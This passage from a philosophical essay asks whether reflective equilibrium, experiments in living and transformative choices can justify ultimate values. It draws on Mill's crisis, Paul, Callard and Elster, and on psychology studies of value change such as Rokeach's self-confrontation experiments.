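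Freivogel also found that reflection brought agents closer together without making them agree. At the start, only 7 per cent of the pairs had commitments that could be combined without contradiction, and at the end 31 per cent did. In a second experiment he tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments on each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only about 22 different end points. He concludes that several views can be justified, but not just any view.

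This is reassuring about whole systems of commitments but not about particular commitments. In all 30 cases, every sentence on the list was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its denial. If the sentences were ultimate values, a person could not be sure of keeping or losing any particular one regardless of where she started. The random sentences also had no content, so the simulations cannot show whether, for example, concern for one's children survives reflection more often than concern for one's reputation.

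It's risky to rely on the exact percentages. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. They declined to draw general conclusions about how well the models perform because the results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model with less optimistic results. In this model, people consider cases one at a time. When an intuition about a case conflicts with a person's principle, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions. All four responses are legitimate, so two people with the same starting point can follow the method correctly and still diverge at the first hard case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter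 designed the model to make equilibrium easy for each individual to reach, but they still found it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a few equilibria, even when its members shared intuitions, starting principles or ways of handling conflicts.

In a later paper, which Brun and colleagues summarise, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let the agents share their classifications of each case. The more agents were in contact, the more likely the group was to converge on one principle. This convergence helps people who need to agree on laws, but it is less helpful to someone asking whether her ultimate values are worth having. The agents converge by treating one another's decisions as precedents, and a group could do that with bad decisions as easily as with good ones.

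Folke Tersman, also in this collection, argues that people should not count a judgment as considered if it is rejected by their epistemic peers, people as well placed to judge as they are. That would remove many of the starting points that lead people to diverge. Tersman admits that it would also leave each person with fewer judgments to build on, which makes it more likely that several equilibria fit those judgments. For ultimate values, the proposal also seems too strong. If Ruth's friends are as thoughtful as she is but don't care about her family's farm, that is hardly evidence that she shouldn't care about it.

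### Whether a bad start can survive

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise a different worry in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone might calmly and sincerely judge that morality requires killing people at random. If he is well informed and stands to gain nothing, the standard account must count this as a considered judgment, and he may still hold it when he reaches equilibrium.

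In the formal model, if a person's initial commitments are exactly what one simple principle implies, then account, systematicity and faithfulness are all at their maximum of 1, and no revision could improve her score. This is true whether the principle is to relieve suffering or to cause it.

Defenders reply that such a person must still face every relevant argument and background theory, and that these will usually weaken his conviction. They add that any test for excluding his judgment in advance would rely on moral or epistemic assumptions that deserve the same scrutiny as everything else. The encyclopedia mentions a comparison with a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable findings despite apparently following scientific procedure. People don't blame science for his findings, but his colleagues can point to fossils that do not depend on his convictions or theirs.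 Someone like Street, who thinks a fully coherent eccentric makes no mistake, denies that anything comparable exists for ultimate values.

Scanlon concedes more to the critics. He says that even if someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium, we need not conclude that they are justified in accepting the principles they reach. We can look for where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. This seems right, but it means reaching equilibrium does not by itself vindicate a person's values. We would also be judging their decisions by our own convictions, and they could use their convictions to judge ours.

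Rawls's exclusion of low-confidence judgments may also help bad starting points survive. Joseph Raz objected that leaving out some of a person's judgments is self-defeating if the aim is to describe her moral capacity. Knight imagines two principles that imply opposite verdicts on ten cases. A person is weakly inclined towards the first principle's verdict in all ten, but in one of them she is also completely confident of the second principle's verdict. If we discard the weak judgments, only that one case counts, and it favours the second principle. Knight allows that one firm conviction might outweigh ten weak ones, but thinks the person should find that out by reflecting.

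The objection is especially important for ultimate values, because new ones often start out weak. The encyclopedia describes a man with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty, without being confident or clear about either. If he may use only his confident judgments, he has to leave out the inclinations most likely to change him. Counting every faint inclination is also a problem, because some are passing moods. Scanlon's compromise is to start with confident judgments for practical reasons and aim to account for the others eventually.

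### Objectivity

If two people follow the method faultlessly and reach opposite conclusions, it is hard to see how either conclusion could be objectively justified. The encyclopedia lists Sem de Maagt among the philosophers who raise this objection. Reflective equilibrium does allow for one kind of error. A man who values military glory for its own sake may discover that this doesn't fit with anything else he believes or cares about, and conclude that he was wrong to value it. But he would be wrong only relative to his other commitments. An objective standard in the stronger sense would apply to him even if valuing glory fitted with all of them, and the search for coherence doesn't supply one.

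Some defenders combine reflective equilibrium with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. They treat coherence as evidence of those facts, though such evidence can mislead. Scanlon adds that if two conflicting views are equally well justified, the right conclusion is pluralism rather than relativism, because it can be an objective fact that neither view is better supported.

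Pluralism is easier to accept about personal values than about justice, because a society can have only one tax code at a time but can include both farmers and emigrants. So Ruth need not be troubled that different people fail to converge, as Smith was when he tied what is desirable to the agreement of rational agents. She has more reason to worry that she herself could have reached either equilibrium.

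### Many idealised selves

Joe Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that the results may differ, and that none of them has authority over her unless she chooses to give it some. Sobel and Rosati doubted that anyone could really appreciate all the lives open to her. Carlsmith's problem would remain even if she could, because several idealised versions of her might each appreciate all those lives and still disagree.

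Ruth might ask what she would want after ten years of studying philosophy, after ten years of raising pigs, or if she were braver. Each version of her could claim to be an improved Ruth. To ask an idealised self which version to trust, she would first have to choose which idealised self to ask.

One response is to look for whatever all the idealised versions have in common. In the seven-sentence example, the agent's two possible end states disagree about most things but both include sentence 5, so she has a better claim to have established that sentence than any of the others. Freivogel's results suggest this approach won't work for people in general, since the equilibria reached from all possible starting points did not all agree on any sentence. But a person asking about her own values begins from roughly one place, and most of his agents who could reach a full equilibrium from a given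 start could reach only one. Whatever survives every reasonable way of reflecting from where she is now would then be fairly secure, though this may not leave her with much. Ruth's two equilibria, for example, have no value in common.

She might also rely on her present opinions about what counts as reflecting well. She presumably trusts the version of herself who has lived both on the farm and abroad more than the version who has had a blow to the head. Relying on these opinions rules out many candidates, and it is no more circular than any other use of her own judgment. But her opinions about good reflection could change too. If Ruth spent ten years in a monastery, she might come to think that wide experience distracts people from what matters.

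Suppose Ruth keeps the farm and learns that she would have been equally settled abroad if she had examined her values in a different order. She does not have to give up the farm, since she still loves it and nothing has shown that loving it is a mistake. But she can no longer say that she chose it because it survived reflection, since life abroad would have survived too, so her reason for staying has to be something about the farm itself.

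## Learning what is worth wanting by trying it

Ruth, who could have settled equally well on her family's farm or abroad, might stop comparing her values and spend a year in another country. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic defence of learning in this way. Mill wanted society to allow "different experiments of living", so that people could prove the worth of a way of life in practice.

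Mill argued that people are fallible and most of their opinions are at best half true, so they need to hear different opinions and see different ways of life. He counted custom as some evidence about how to live, since it reflects what other people have learned from experience. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or they may have drawn correct lessons that don't suit the person now deciding. Someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom also gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mill thus treated wanting the right things as a skill that people improve by making choices.

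One might object that trying a way of life tests only the means to an end. A woman who enters a convent to see whether it will make her happy may learn that it doesn't, but she is no nearer to knowing whether she should seek happiness. An experiment can revise an ultimate value only if its result bears on the end itself. Mill's early life may be an example of such an experiment.

### Mill's crisis

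James Mill educated his son, John Stuart Mill, at home to continue the work of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains that, for Bentham, pleasures do not differ in quality and the relation between a pleasure and its object is arbitrary. On this view, a good education could attach a child's pleasures to whatever benefits everyone. John's teachers tried to do this with praise, blame, reward and punishment.

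In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls that after first reading Bentham at fifteen he wanted to be "a reformer of the world", and that he thought his happiness secure because there would always be more to reform. This seemed to work until the autumn of 1826, when he asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. "The end had ceased to charm," he wrote, and he could no longer take any interest in the means. He went on working and giving speeches through the winter by force of habit. He still believed that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but this belief did not make him care about them.

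Within about six months Mill was reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, and he wept at a scene in which a boy whose father has died promises to take his place in the family. He was relieved to find that he could still feel something. Ordinary pleasures slowly came back, though the depression also returned, sometimes for months. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth's shorter poems, which convinced him that there is lasting happiness in quiet contemplation and that the habit of analysis need not destroy it.

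Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's life as a test of Bentham's conception of the good. If the conception was right, someone who took pleasure in the general happiness and spent his days promoting it should have flourished. Mill met both conditions but stopped caring about anything. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, explains that Mill's father performed the experiment, and that Mill could refute the theory because he had a crisis for which it offered no remedy.

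Mill then came to think that people must cultivate their feelings as well as their intellects, and he later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. This new conception of the good could explain what had happened to him. Analysis had worn away feelings that were tied to their objects only by training, and Wordsworth's poetry gave him pleasures that survived analysis. For Anderson, the "crucial test" of a conception of the good is whether it gives a person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling and that explains and resolves her predicament.

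That standard seems too easy to meet. Mill compares his mood before the crisis to that of people on the point of converting to Methodism, struck by their first "conviction of sin". Suppose he had converted that winter. He would have explained his misery as sin and his relief as grace, and would probably have found the explanation compelling. Methodism would then have passed the test that Bentham's theory failed. Anderson could reply that Mill's actual explanation was true as well as compelling, but we would need evidence for that besides his recovery.

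### Other explanations of the episode

A Benthamite could keep the theory of the good and blame the way Mill was taught. Mill himself complains that his teachers had thought only superficially about how to make the right associations last.

Depression may explain Mill's crisis better than the failure of one ideal does. He was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, and he lost his ambition and his pleasure in music along with his interest in reform. The *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* traces the crisis partly to his hothouse upbringing and to a hard year spent editing Bentham. Many depressed people recover within months regardless of what they read, and Mill was much better before he read Wordsworth.

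In his worst period, Mill had read all of Byron, hoping that a poet of strong feelings would rouse some in him, but he felt worse. This is weak evidence that not just any poet would have helped, though he read Wordsworth at a better time. Mill also gave Wordsworth's poems to his friend John Roebuck, a man of action, who still preferred Byron. So even if the poems cured Mill, Roebuck could learn very little from Mill's experiment about how to live.

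Mill is the only witness to his own crisis. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls Mill's *Autobiography* "notoriously guarded". Mill drafted it in 1853–54, more than twenty-five years after the crisis, and then cut passages that showed emotion about his father. By then he had long held the views that his story supports.

Even if the crisis did refute something, it may not have been an ultimate value. Mill says he never doubted that happiness is the end of life. He changed his mind about how people reach it, and came to think they do so by caring about something else for its own sake. For a long time he even valued Wordsworth mainly for what the poems had done for him. Judging by his beliefs, then, he revised a theory about how to reach happiness. But his desires also changed. For some months he did not want the general good at all, though he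 had wanted it for its own sake and still believed in its importance. When the desire came back it was milder, and poetry and contemplation now mattered to him too. His ultimate values do seem to have changed, but more because of low spirits, time and poems than because of any argument.

### What a good experiment on values would need

Someone who wants to learn from an experiment on her values should say beforehand what she expects, so that the results can count against the way of life she is trying. She also needs a comparison. If Ruth is happier after a year abroad, that may be only because she has paid off her debts, and she would have been just as happy if she had stayed home. And the experiment should not change her in a way that guarantees what she will conclude.

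The last condition is hard to meet even in an experiment on a whole village. Early in the nineteenth century, Robert Owen ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, where he housed, fed and educated the workers according to his own social principles. Schliesser points out that Owen thought he was testing the principles, not the people. He had a rough comparison, since his father-in-law had earlier tried something similar with less control over village life, and the mills made a great deal of money. But Owen did not share his data, and the villagers were taught his principles from early childhood. If they were content, the reason could have been that the principles were good or only that they had been taught to accept them.

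A person who tries a way of life to learn whether it is worth wanting may struggle to judge it both before and after. Before she enters a convent, she knows too little about life there, and after ten years, the convent has shaped the standards she judges it by. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed ranking pleasures by asking people who have experienced both kinds. This addresses the judges' ignorance but not how experience has changed their standards. For example, a heroin addict has experienced both heroin and sobriety, but few people would say that his choice settles which is better.

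An engineer who suspects that heat has damaged a thermometer can check it against one that wasn't exposed to the heat. Ruth's closest equivalent to that second thermometer is a friend who knew her before she left but stayed home herself. The friend may notice that Ruth has become harder or more cheerful, but she lacks the experience Ruth went abroad to get.

Small, reversible steps help people learn what is worth wanting. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses, advised people to ease into big decisions, for example by living with a partner before marrying. Someone who can still leave is under less pressure to talk herself into being content, and she still has most of her old outlook to judge with. But a short trial can leave out what matters most. For example, a week's retreat does not show anyone what it is like to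 have taken vows. A long series of small steps can also change a person as much as one big step would, if each changes her just enough to make the next look reasonable.

### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices allow no trial at all. In the story that opens Paul's (2019) *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Dracula comes to you at midnight and offers to make you a vampire, and you have only a few moments to decide. All the vampires you meet recommend it, including a friend who once found the idea of drinking blood disgusting. He tells you that you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you are one. Paul's real cases include emigrating, joining the army and, above all, having a first child. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

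1. People ordinarily make such choices by comparing what each life would be like for them and choosing the one with the higher expected value.
2. Some experiences are so new that nobody can know what they are like without having them.
3. So a person who has not had such an experience cannot assign a value to the life that follows it.
4. Some of these experiences also change what she cares about most, which leaves it unclear whether her present or her later preferences should count.
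5. So she cannot make these choices rationally in the ordinary way.

Several critics reject the second premise in the case of parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has helped bring up a much younger brother already knows a good deal about parenthood. Paul answers that helping to raise the brother may have already transformed such a person. This reply protects the premise, but it means fewer parents face the problem than Paul first seemed to suggest.

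Others accept the second premise and deny that the third follows. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that we can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that anyone who relies on other people's ratings is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her. That is true, but if the ratings are good evidence, it is hard to see why she should mind.

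It is less certain that other people's experiences are good evidence. A woman may not know which other people resemble her. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Sarah Moss's work, half of all mothers find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural can't assume that her own chance is a half. And if the box also changed what people enjoy, their enjoyment would be much weaker evidence about whether to look inside. Paul herself raises this doubt about the vampires when she wonders whether Dracula's bite "twists their psychological desires".

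In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) tries to solve the problem in the fourth premise. He says he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and choose the option that ranks highest on a weighted combination of those values.

Suppose that Maya is deciding whether to have a child, and leave her past selves aside. Her present self gives a childless life 8 points and parenthood 4. If she stays childless, her later self will give that life 7. If she has a child, the experience of people like her suggests a four in five chance that her later self will give parenthood 10, and a one in five chance that she will give it 5, which averages 9. If $w$ is the weight of her present self, the two options score

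$$V(\text{child}) = 4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w$$

$$V(\text{no child}) = 8w + 7(1-w) = 7 + w$$

Having the child scores higher only if her present self gets less than a third of the weight. The result also depends on all the selves using the same scale. If parents just use higher numbers, and the average of 9 should be 7, having the child never scores higher as long as her present self has any weight. The encyclopedia notes that such comparisons between selves are difficult, and that Paul objects to treating one's future self as another person.

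The proposal has a further drawback for someone who wants to know whether an experience has taught her what is worth wanting. It gives weight to a vampire's taste for blood simply because the vampire will have it. Parfit described a young Russian socialist, heir to a large estate, who told his wife to regard him as dead if he ever lost his ideals. The socialist would give no weight to the preferences of the comfortable landowner he might become. Pettigrew could give those preferences a low weight, but then he would need a way to tell corruption from growth. He recognises the difficulty in a paper on nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option. There he takes up a worry, raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

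Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. A woman deciding whether to become a parent asks whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she will become, rather than whether she will enjoy it. She can answer this using her current preferences. Critics object that curiosity is a poor reason for bringing a child into the world, and that it can't settle a choice between two lives that would both transform her. She also can't infer from her curiosity that the change will be for the better, since a person can discover who she will become and be worse for it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that some people come out of a war kinder and others more callous.

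### Working towards a value one cannot yet see

Agnes Callard doubts that even parenthood is usually a leap, because people often prepare for it over a long time. She uses the word "aspiration" for the process of working one's way into a new value. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) is a student who takes a class because she wants to appreciate classical music more than she does. She will think she has failed if the music still bores her, whereas an equally bored classmate who wants only a good grade will be satisfied with a high mark.

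Her reason for taking the class is not obvious, because she can't yet give the one a music lover would give. She may believe that classical music is valuable, but *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* distinguishes believing that a thing is valuable from valuing it, which also involves characteristic feelings and actions. Her case also differs from that of Kate, who needed some career and settled on surgery, because another hobby would not be an adequate substitute for music. Callard says that the student acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that anticipates a better one. In an interview excerpted on Leiter Reports (2018), Callard discusses her claim that such reasons can make people rational "even when you know that your reasons aren't exactly the right ones".

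Callard may have made her student unnecessarily strange. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, objects that her characters respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Most people who sign up for a music appreciation class already like some of the music. Williams would say that the student can start from this liking and extend it by listening and imagining, without any new kind of reason. Callard might reply that liking a few tunes is a reason to play those tunes again, not to sit through a late Beethoven quartet. But the student may also be curious about what her musical friends hear in the quartet, and this curiosity is a desire she already has.

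Proleptic reasons alone also can't make it rational to begin, because a recruit to a sect could have the same kind. He can't yet see what is holy about the leader, feels that the defect is in himself, and hopes to understand later. He may also have to hand over his savings and stop seeing his sister before he learns anything. The student is in a better position for ordinary reasons. People whose judgement she trusts on other subjects love this music, and they gain nothing if she joins them. She has already enjoyed a little of it. If she hears nothing more in it by the spring, she can drop the class and will have lost a few evenings. It is therefore rational for her to begin even though she cannot say what she will find.

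### The fox and the grapes

If the student comes to love the quartets, or Ruth comes to love living abroad, each will probably say that she tried it and learned its value. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives another explanation, which is that she may have unconsciously adjusted her preference to what she could get. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and his example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguishes adaptive preferences from those that come from learning, and from those that people deliberately train themselves to have because the options are available, as the Stoics recommended.

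One suspicion about experiments in living is that people think more of a way of life because they can't get out of it, just as the fox disparages the grapes he can't reach. A man who has emigrated, sold his house and told everyone he is never coming back has a strong motive to find that he likes the place. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something profound they could not have learned otherwise. But parents who had merely adapted to having a child might feel this too.

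Elster's main test for telling a learned preference from an adaptive one is whether it reverses when the options change. If someone learned that she dislikes city life by living in a city, she will not start to like it just because a cheap flat comes up. If she had only adapted to being unable to afford the city, she may now want to move there. Elster adds that if a person is free to leave and still wants to stay, necessity cannot explain her preference. Both tests work well for choices that can be reversed, such as moving to a city, but badly for becoming a parent, which cannot be undone, and for adaptive preferences held so long that they have become habits.

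We can also ask whether the person has become more discerning. The student who has learned to appreciate quartets can tell a lively performance from a dull one, and now finds fault with some of the pieces she used to like. Someone who has merely made peace with her situation tends to praise all of it. The student's discernment is useful evidence that she is responding to something in the music, but it does not prove that the music is worth loving, since a sect can also teach its members to make very fine distinctions.

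Comparing people would help more. If chance sends some people to the country and others to the city, and each group comes to prefer where it lives, they have probably adapted to where they were sent. If both groups come to prefer the country, adaptation can't explain why the people in the city do. Lives are seldom assigned at random, but the same reasoning applies to a single person who turns against the life she has. Adaptation should have made Mill more attached to reform, since he had the training, friends and opportunity for it and had staked his happiness on it, so it explains his crisis poorly, even if depression contributed. A person's motives for being content may help her come to love a way of life, but if she gives it up after years of trying to love it, she has usually had to overcome those motives.

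## What experiments on people show about value change

Mill's crisis happened to one man, so there is no way to know how his values would have changed without it. Psychologists have tried to change the values of groups of people, usually university students, and compared them with similar students who got no intervention. These studies can separate the effect of a lesson or an argument from changes that would have happened anyway, but they rely on rather crude measures of what people care about.

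### What the studies measure

Researchers cannot observe people's ultimate values directly, so they ask people to rate or rank words that name values, ask them to judge moral questions, or watch what they do.

Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, devised the ranking method that most of the early studies used. He distinguished terminal values, or desirable end states of existence, from instrumental values, or desirable ways of behaving. His survey lists eighteen of each, and people rank each list by importance. The terminal values include freedom, equality, national security and a comfortable life, and the instrumental values include honesty, ambition and obedience. These categories do not quite match ultimate and instrumental values in the philosophical sense, because a person can care about honesty for its own sake and want national security only so that her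 family will be safe. The survey records how important each value is to a person, but not why.

Rankings are also relative. If a woman moves equality from eleventh place to eighth, three other values each drop a place, even if she cares about them as much as ever.

Many people find the ranking hard. Rokeach, quoted in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), admits that people often feel sure they ranked the values more or less at random. When groups of college students rank the list twice, the typical correlation between a student's two orders is between 0.61 and 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual correlations range from below -0.30, which means a partly reversed order, to above 0.90. Since rankings change a good deal even when nobody is trying to change them, we can learn little from an experiment without a control group.

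People's rankings of their values have some connection with their behaviour. Waddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, describes a study of line workers who filled in a questionnaire with a pencil the researchers supplied. Those who sent the pencil back ranked honesty higher than those who kept it. In another set of studies, 193 sixth graders had a chance to cheat, and their rankings of honesty correlated with whether they did. But the researchers tentatively concluded that the worst cheats ranked honesty higher than children who cheated somewhat less. Children can rank honesty highly because they care about it or because they want to look honest.

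Behaviour and moral verdicts are not obviously better evidence of ultimate values. A student who stops buying beef may have begun to care about cattle, or may have cared all along and only just learned how farmers treat them. A moral verdict is a belief, and a person can adopt one without any change in what they want.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

Rokeach tried to change people's values by showing them an inconsistency they had not noticed. In his main experiment, Michigan State students ranked the terminal values and then guessed the average ranking at their university. The experimenter showed them the actual averages for 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh. He commented that Michigan State students seemed much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's.

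Next, the students said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it. They then saw a second table, which divided students by their answers to this question. Those who had joined a demonstration ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth. Sympathisers who had never joined one ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and students who did not sympathise ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights care a lot about their own freedom but are indifferent to the freedom of others. Finally, the students compared their own rankings with the tables and marked each one as satisfactory or not. A control group only ranked the values.

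Rokeach tested the students again after three weeks, after three to five months, and after fifteen to seventeen months. More than 300 students took the last test. By then, the treated students had moved equality up by an average of about 2.7 places, compared with 0.3 in the control group. They had also moved freedom up by 1.6 places, compared with 0.2. Their attitudes to civil rights had not become more egalitarian after three weeks, but they had by both later tests.

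The students also received a letter inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation. McLellan reports that the treated students were significantly more likely to do things like join the NAACP, and that researchers observed such differences as late as 21 months after the session.

This is an impressive result for a single session. Students might rank equality higher to please an experimenter, but this would hardly explain why they joined the NAACP months later. It is less clear that their ultimate values changed. A student might always have cared about other people's freedom without realising that the word "equality" on the list covered it. Once the experimenter had, in effect, told her that it did, she could rank the word higher without caring about anything new. She could then have joined the NAACP because the session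 had reminded her of an old concern.

Rokeach's own explanation is that the students became dissatisfied with themselves. Most had grown up thinking of themselves as fair-minded and tolerant, and ranking equality low did not fit that self-conception, so they changed the ranking. McLellan adds that an experimenter cannot create such a self-conception, only bring out one the student already has. On this account, something deeper than the ranking stayed the same, as the redescription objection would lead us to expect. The student had wanted to be fair all along and discovered that fair people care about equality. Her new concern for equality might then be a realizer desire, like the wish not to yell at the drunk under the window.

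### Which part of the session mattered

McLellan tried to find out which parts of the procedure were necessary. About 300 students ranked the values. Three weeks later, he assigned them at random to a control group or to one of four versions of the session, and after another four weeks they ranked the values again. The table shows how many places higher each group ranked equality and freedom than the control group did in the final ranking, after a statistical adjustment for earlier rankings.

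| What the session included | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own rankings, other students' rankings, experimenter's interpretation | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Other students' rankings and interpretation | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Own and other students' rankings, no interpretation | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Own rankings and interpretation, no data on other students | 0.28 | -0.20 |

The full session clearly raised both freedom and equality. The version in which students did not rank their own values clearly raised freedom, but its effect on equality was borderline. The other two versions had no detectable effect.

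The students who received no interpretation came closest to reflecting for themselves. They had all the data, and the experimenter asked them to write down what they thought it meant, but their values hardly changed. McLellan had predicted this, arguing that people protect themselves from unwelcome discoveries and need somebody else to explain them. If so, private reflection is less likely to change a person's values, since it happens without that help.

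The students who heard the interpretation without any data on other students did not change either. McLellan takes this as evidence that suggestion alone cannot produce the effect, and the students do seem to have wanted evidence before they accepted a criticism. But the tables showed how other people rank values. That might convince a student that she has the same priorities as people she disapproves of, but it would not show her how much equality is worth.

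The rise in freedom is odd, because the experimenter had criticised students for caring about their own freedom and neglecting other people's, which if anything might have led them to rank it lower. The tables may explain the rise. In McLellan's sample, freedom had the second-highest average rank of the eighteen values, so the table put it second. But its average rank was much lower than second place, and the control students gave it an average rank of 5.75 at the end of the study. Many students must have looked at the table and concluded that their peers prized freedom more than they themselves did. Some may have moved towards what they took to be the majority view.

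The effect on equality was also smaller than it looks. In the three weeks before the session, the students who later received the full version had moved equality down about half a place. They moved it up 1.5 places after the session, ending only about one place above where they had first ranked it.

Other Michigan State students read altered versions of the argument. In one version, happiness replaced freedom, so the accusation was that opponents of civil rights care about their own happiness but no one else's. Six weeks later, the 52 students who read it ranked equality about 2.3 places higher than before. In another version, labour unions also replaced civil rights, and the 37 students who read it changed no more than a control group. The groups were small, and the contrast in the labour union table was less stark. Still, if noticing an inconsistency were enough to change a value, both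 versions should have had some effect. Perhaps students were much more ashamed to resemble opponents of civil rights than opponents of unions.

Shame is not always a bad guide, since someone who feels ashamed because she has been selfish is responding to something relevant. But how ashamed a student felt depended on what people at her university admired around 1970, and a student elsewhere might have felt ashamed of the opposite ranking.

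### Changes that did not last, and changes that flatter

Waddell used a similar procedure to try to make black students at Southern University in Louisiana more militant. He replaced many of the values on Rokeach's list and showed the students that black students who weren't oriented towards helping black people ranked "a world at peace" first. He suggested that anyone with this ranking cared more about peace than about the oppressive conditions black people had to live in. Immediately afterwards, the treated students ranked the targeted values differently from the control group, but three and six weeks later there was no difference.

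McLellan suspects that the students changed immediately only in response to what the experiment seemed to demand of them. He also suggests why the change did not last. Rokeach's students could value equality more without giving up freedom, but Waddell's had to give up peace, and they may not have been ashamed of valuing it. This is plausible, but McLellan concedes that research on value change had not yet measured how people see themselves. If researchers infer how a student sees herself from whether the procedure worked on her, no failure can count against Rokeach's theory.

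Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, tested the theory more strictly by dividing students into two groups in advance. All of them had ranked equality thirteenth or lower. Grube hypothesised that this low ranking clashed with how students in the first group saw themselves, but not with how those in the second did. Both groups went through a session designed to raise equality's ranking. Five weeks later, it had risen significantly only in the first group. Grube concluded that self-confrontation can change values only in a direction that maintains or enhances self-esteem.

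If he is right, people who examine their values this way will tend to end up with the values they would like to think they have. This can be an improvement, since many people would like to think they are kinder than they are. But the same process would make a man who is proud of being ruthless more ruthless. Grube's experiment is only a partial test of his conclusion, because he tried to make both groups value equality more, and neither group value it less.

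The procedure can fail even when it encourages a flattering change. It did not change the values of new infantry officers who had rated accomplishment, national security or physical fitness low, although most officers presumably like to think of themselves as fit.

In an early experiment, described in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen gave students part of a speech in which a well-known social psychologist argued that "a world of beauty" deserves a higher rank than most people give it. The students raised its rank, and those retested a month later had not lowered it again, though they were not a random sample. McLellan thinks the speech worked by making students who cared about the environment notice a gap between their values and their self-image. But the speech also gave them reasons to value beauty, so the result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation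 that some of them found those reasons convincing.

### Asking people for their reasons

The researchers in these experiments had a particular change in mind, whereas Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, asked people to think about why they held their values. They suspected that many values are truisms, which nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few reasons for them. In a podcast interview, Opinion Science's *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio later spoke of people's "low cognitive arsenal" for explaining their values.

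In the first experiment, 77 undergraduates analysed their reasons either for values that concern other people's welfare or for liking or disliking various drinks. Analysing reasons for the values changed the students' ratings of those values. In a second experiment, with 138 students, the ratings changed only when the researchers had not supplied supporting reasons beforehand. In a third, with 144 students, the effect appeared across a range of personality differences.

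This is better evidence than Rokeach's that reflection alone can change people's ratings, because the students saw no table of their peers' values and nobody accused them of anything. But the new ratings were not clearly better. In the third experiment, the new ratings predicted the students' related attitudes less well than the old ones had, but only among students who readily adapt their behaviour to what a situation seems to call for. If those students had been discovering what they really valued, their new ratings should have fitted their other attitudes at least as well as the old ones did. It seems more likely that they based their new ratings on whatever reasons had come to mind.

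A Humean might add that Maio and Olson put their subjects in an unfair position. If ultimate desires have no reasons behind them, as Hubin holds, a student who wants to help people for its own sake has no reason to give when asked why. She may then conclude that helping matters less to her than she thought. On this view she would be mistaken, because she lacks a reason to give when the value is ultimate, however much it matters to her.

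Reflection can also make a value harder to change. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, had some students work out a defence of equality before reading a message that attacked it. The message persuaded these students less than those who had prepared no defence. So it may matter a good deal whether a person first thinks about a value by herself or first meets an argument against it, even if she eventually considers all the arguments on both sides.

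### Twenty-five more recent experiments

Most psychologists now use Shalom Schwartz's classification of values, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Values with similar aims, such as caring for friends and caring for everyone, are next to each other, and values with conflicting aims, such as caring for friends and having power over people, are on opposite sides. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed fourteen articles that used this classification. The articles reported 25 experiments, mostly on undergraduates and with more women than men, in samples of 4 to 276 people. The review concludes that it is possible to induce "voluntary" value change, though the experimenters usually chose the direction.

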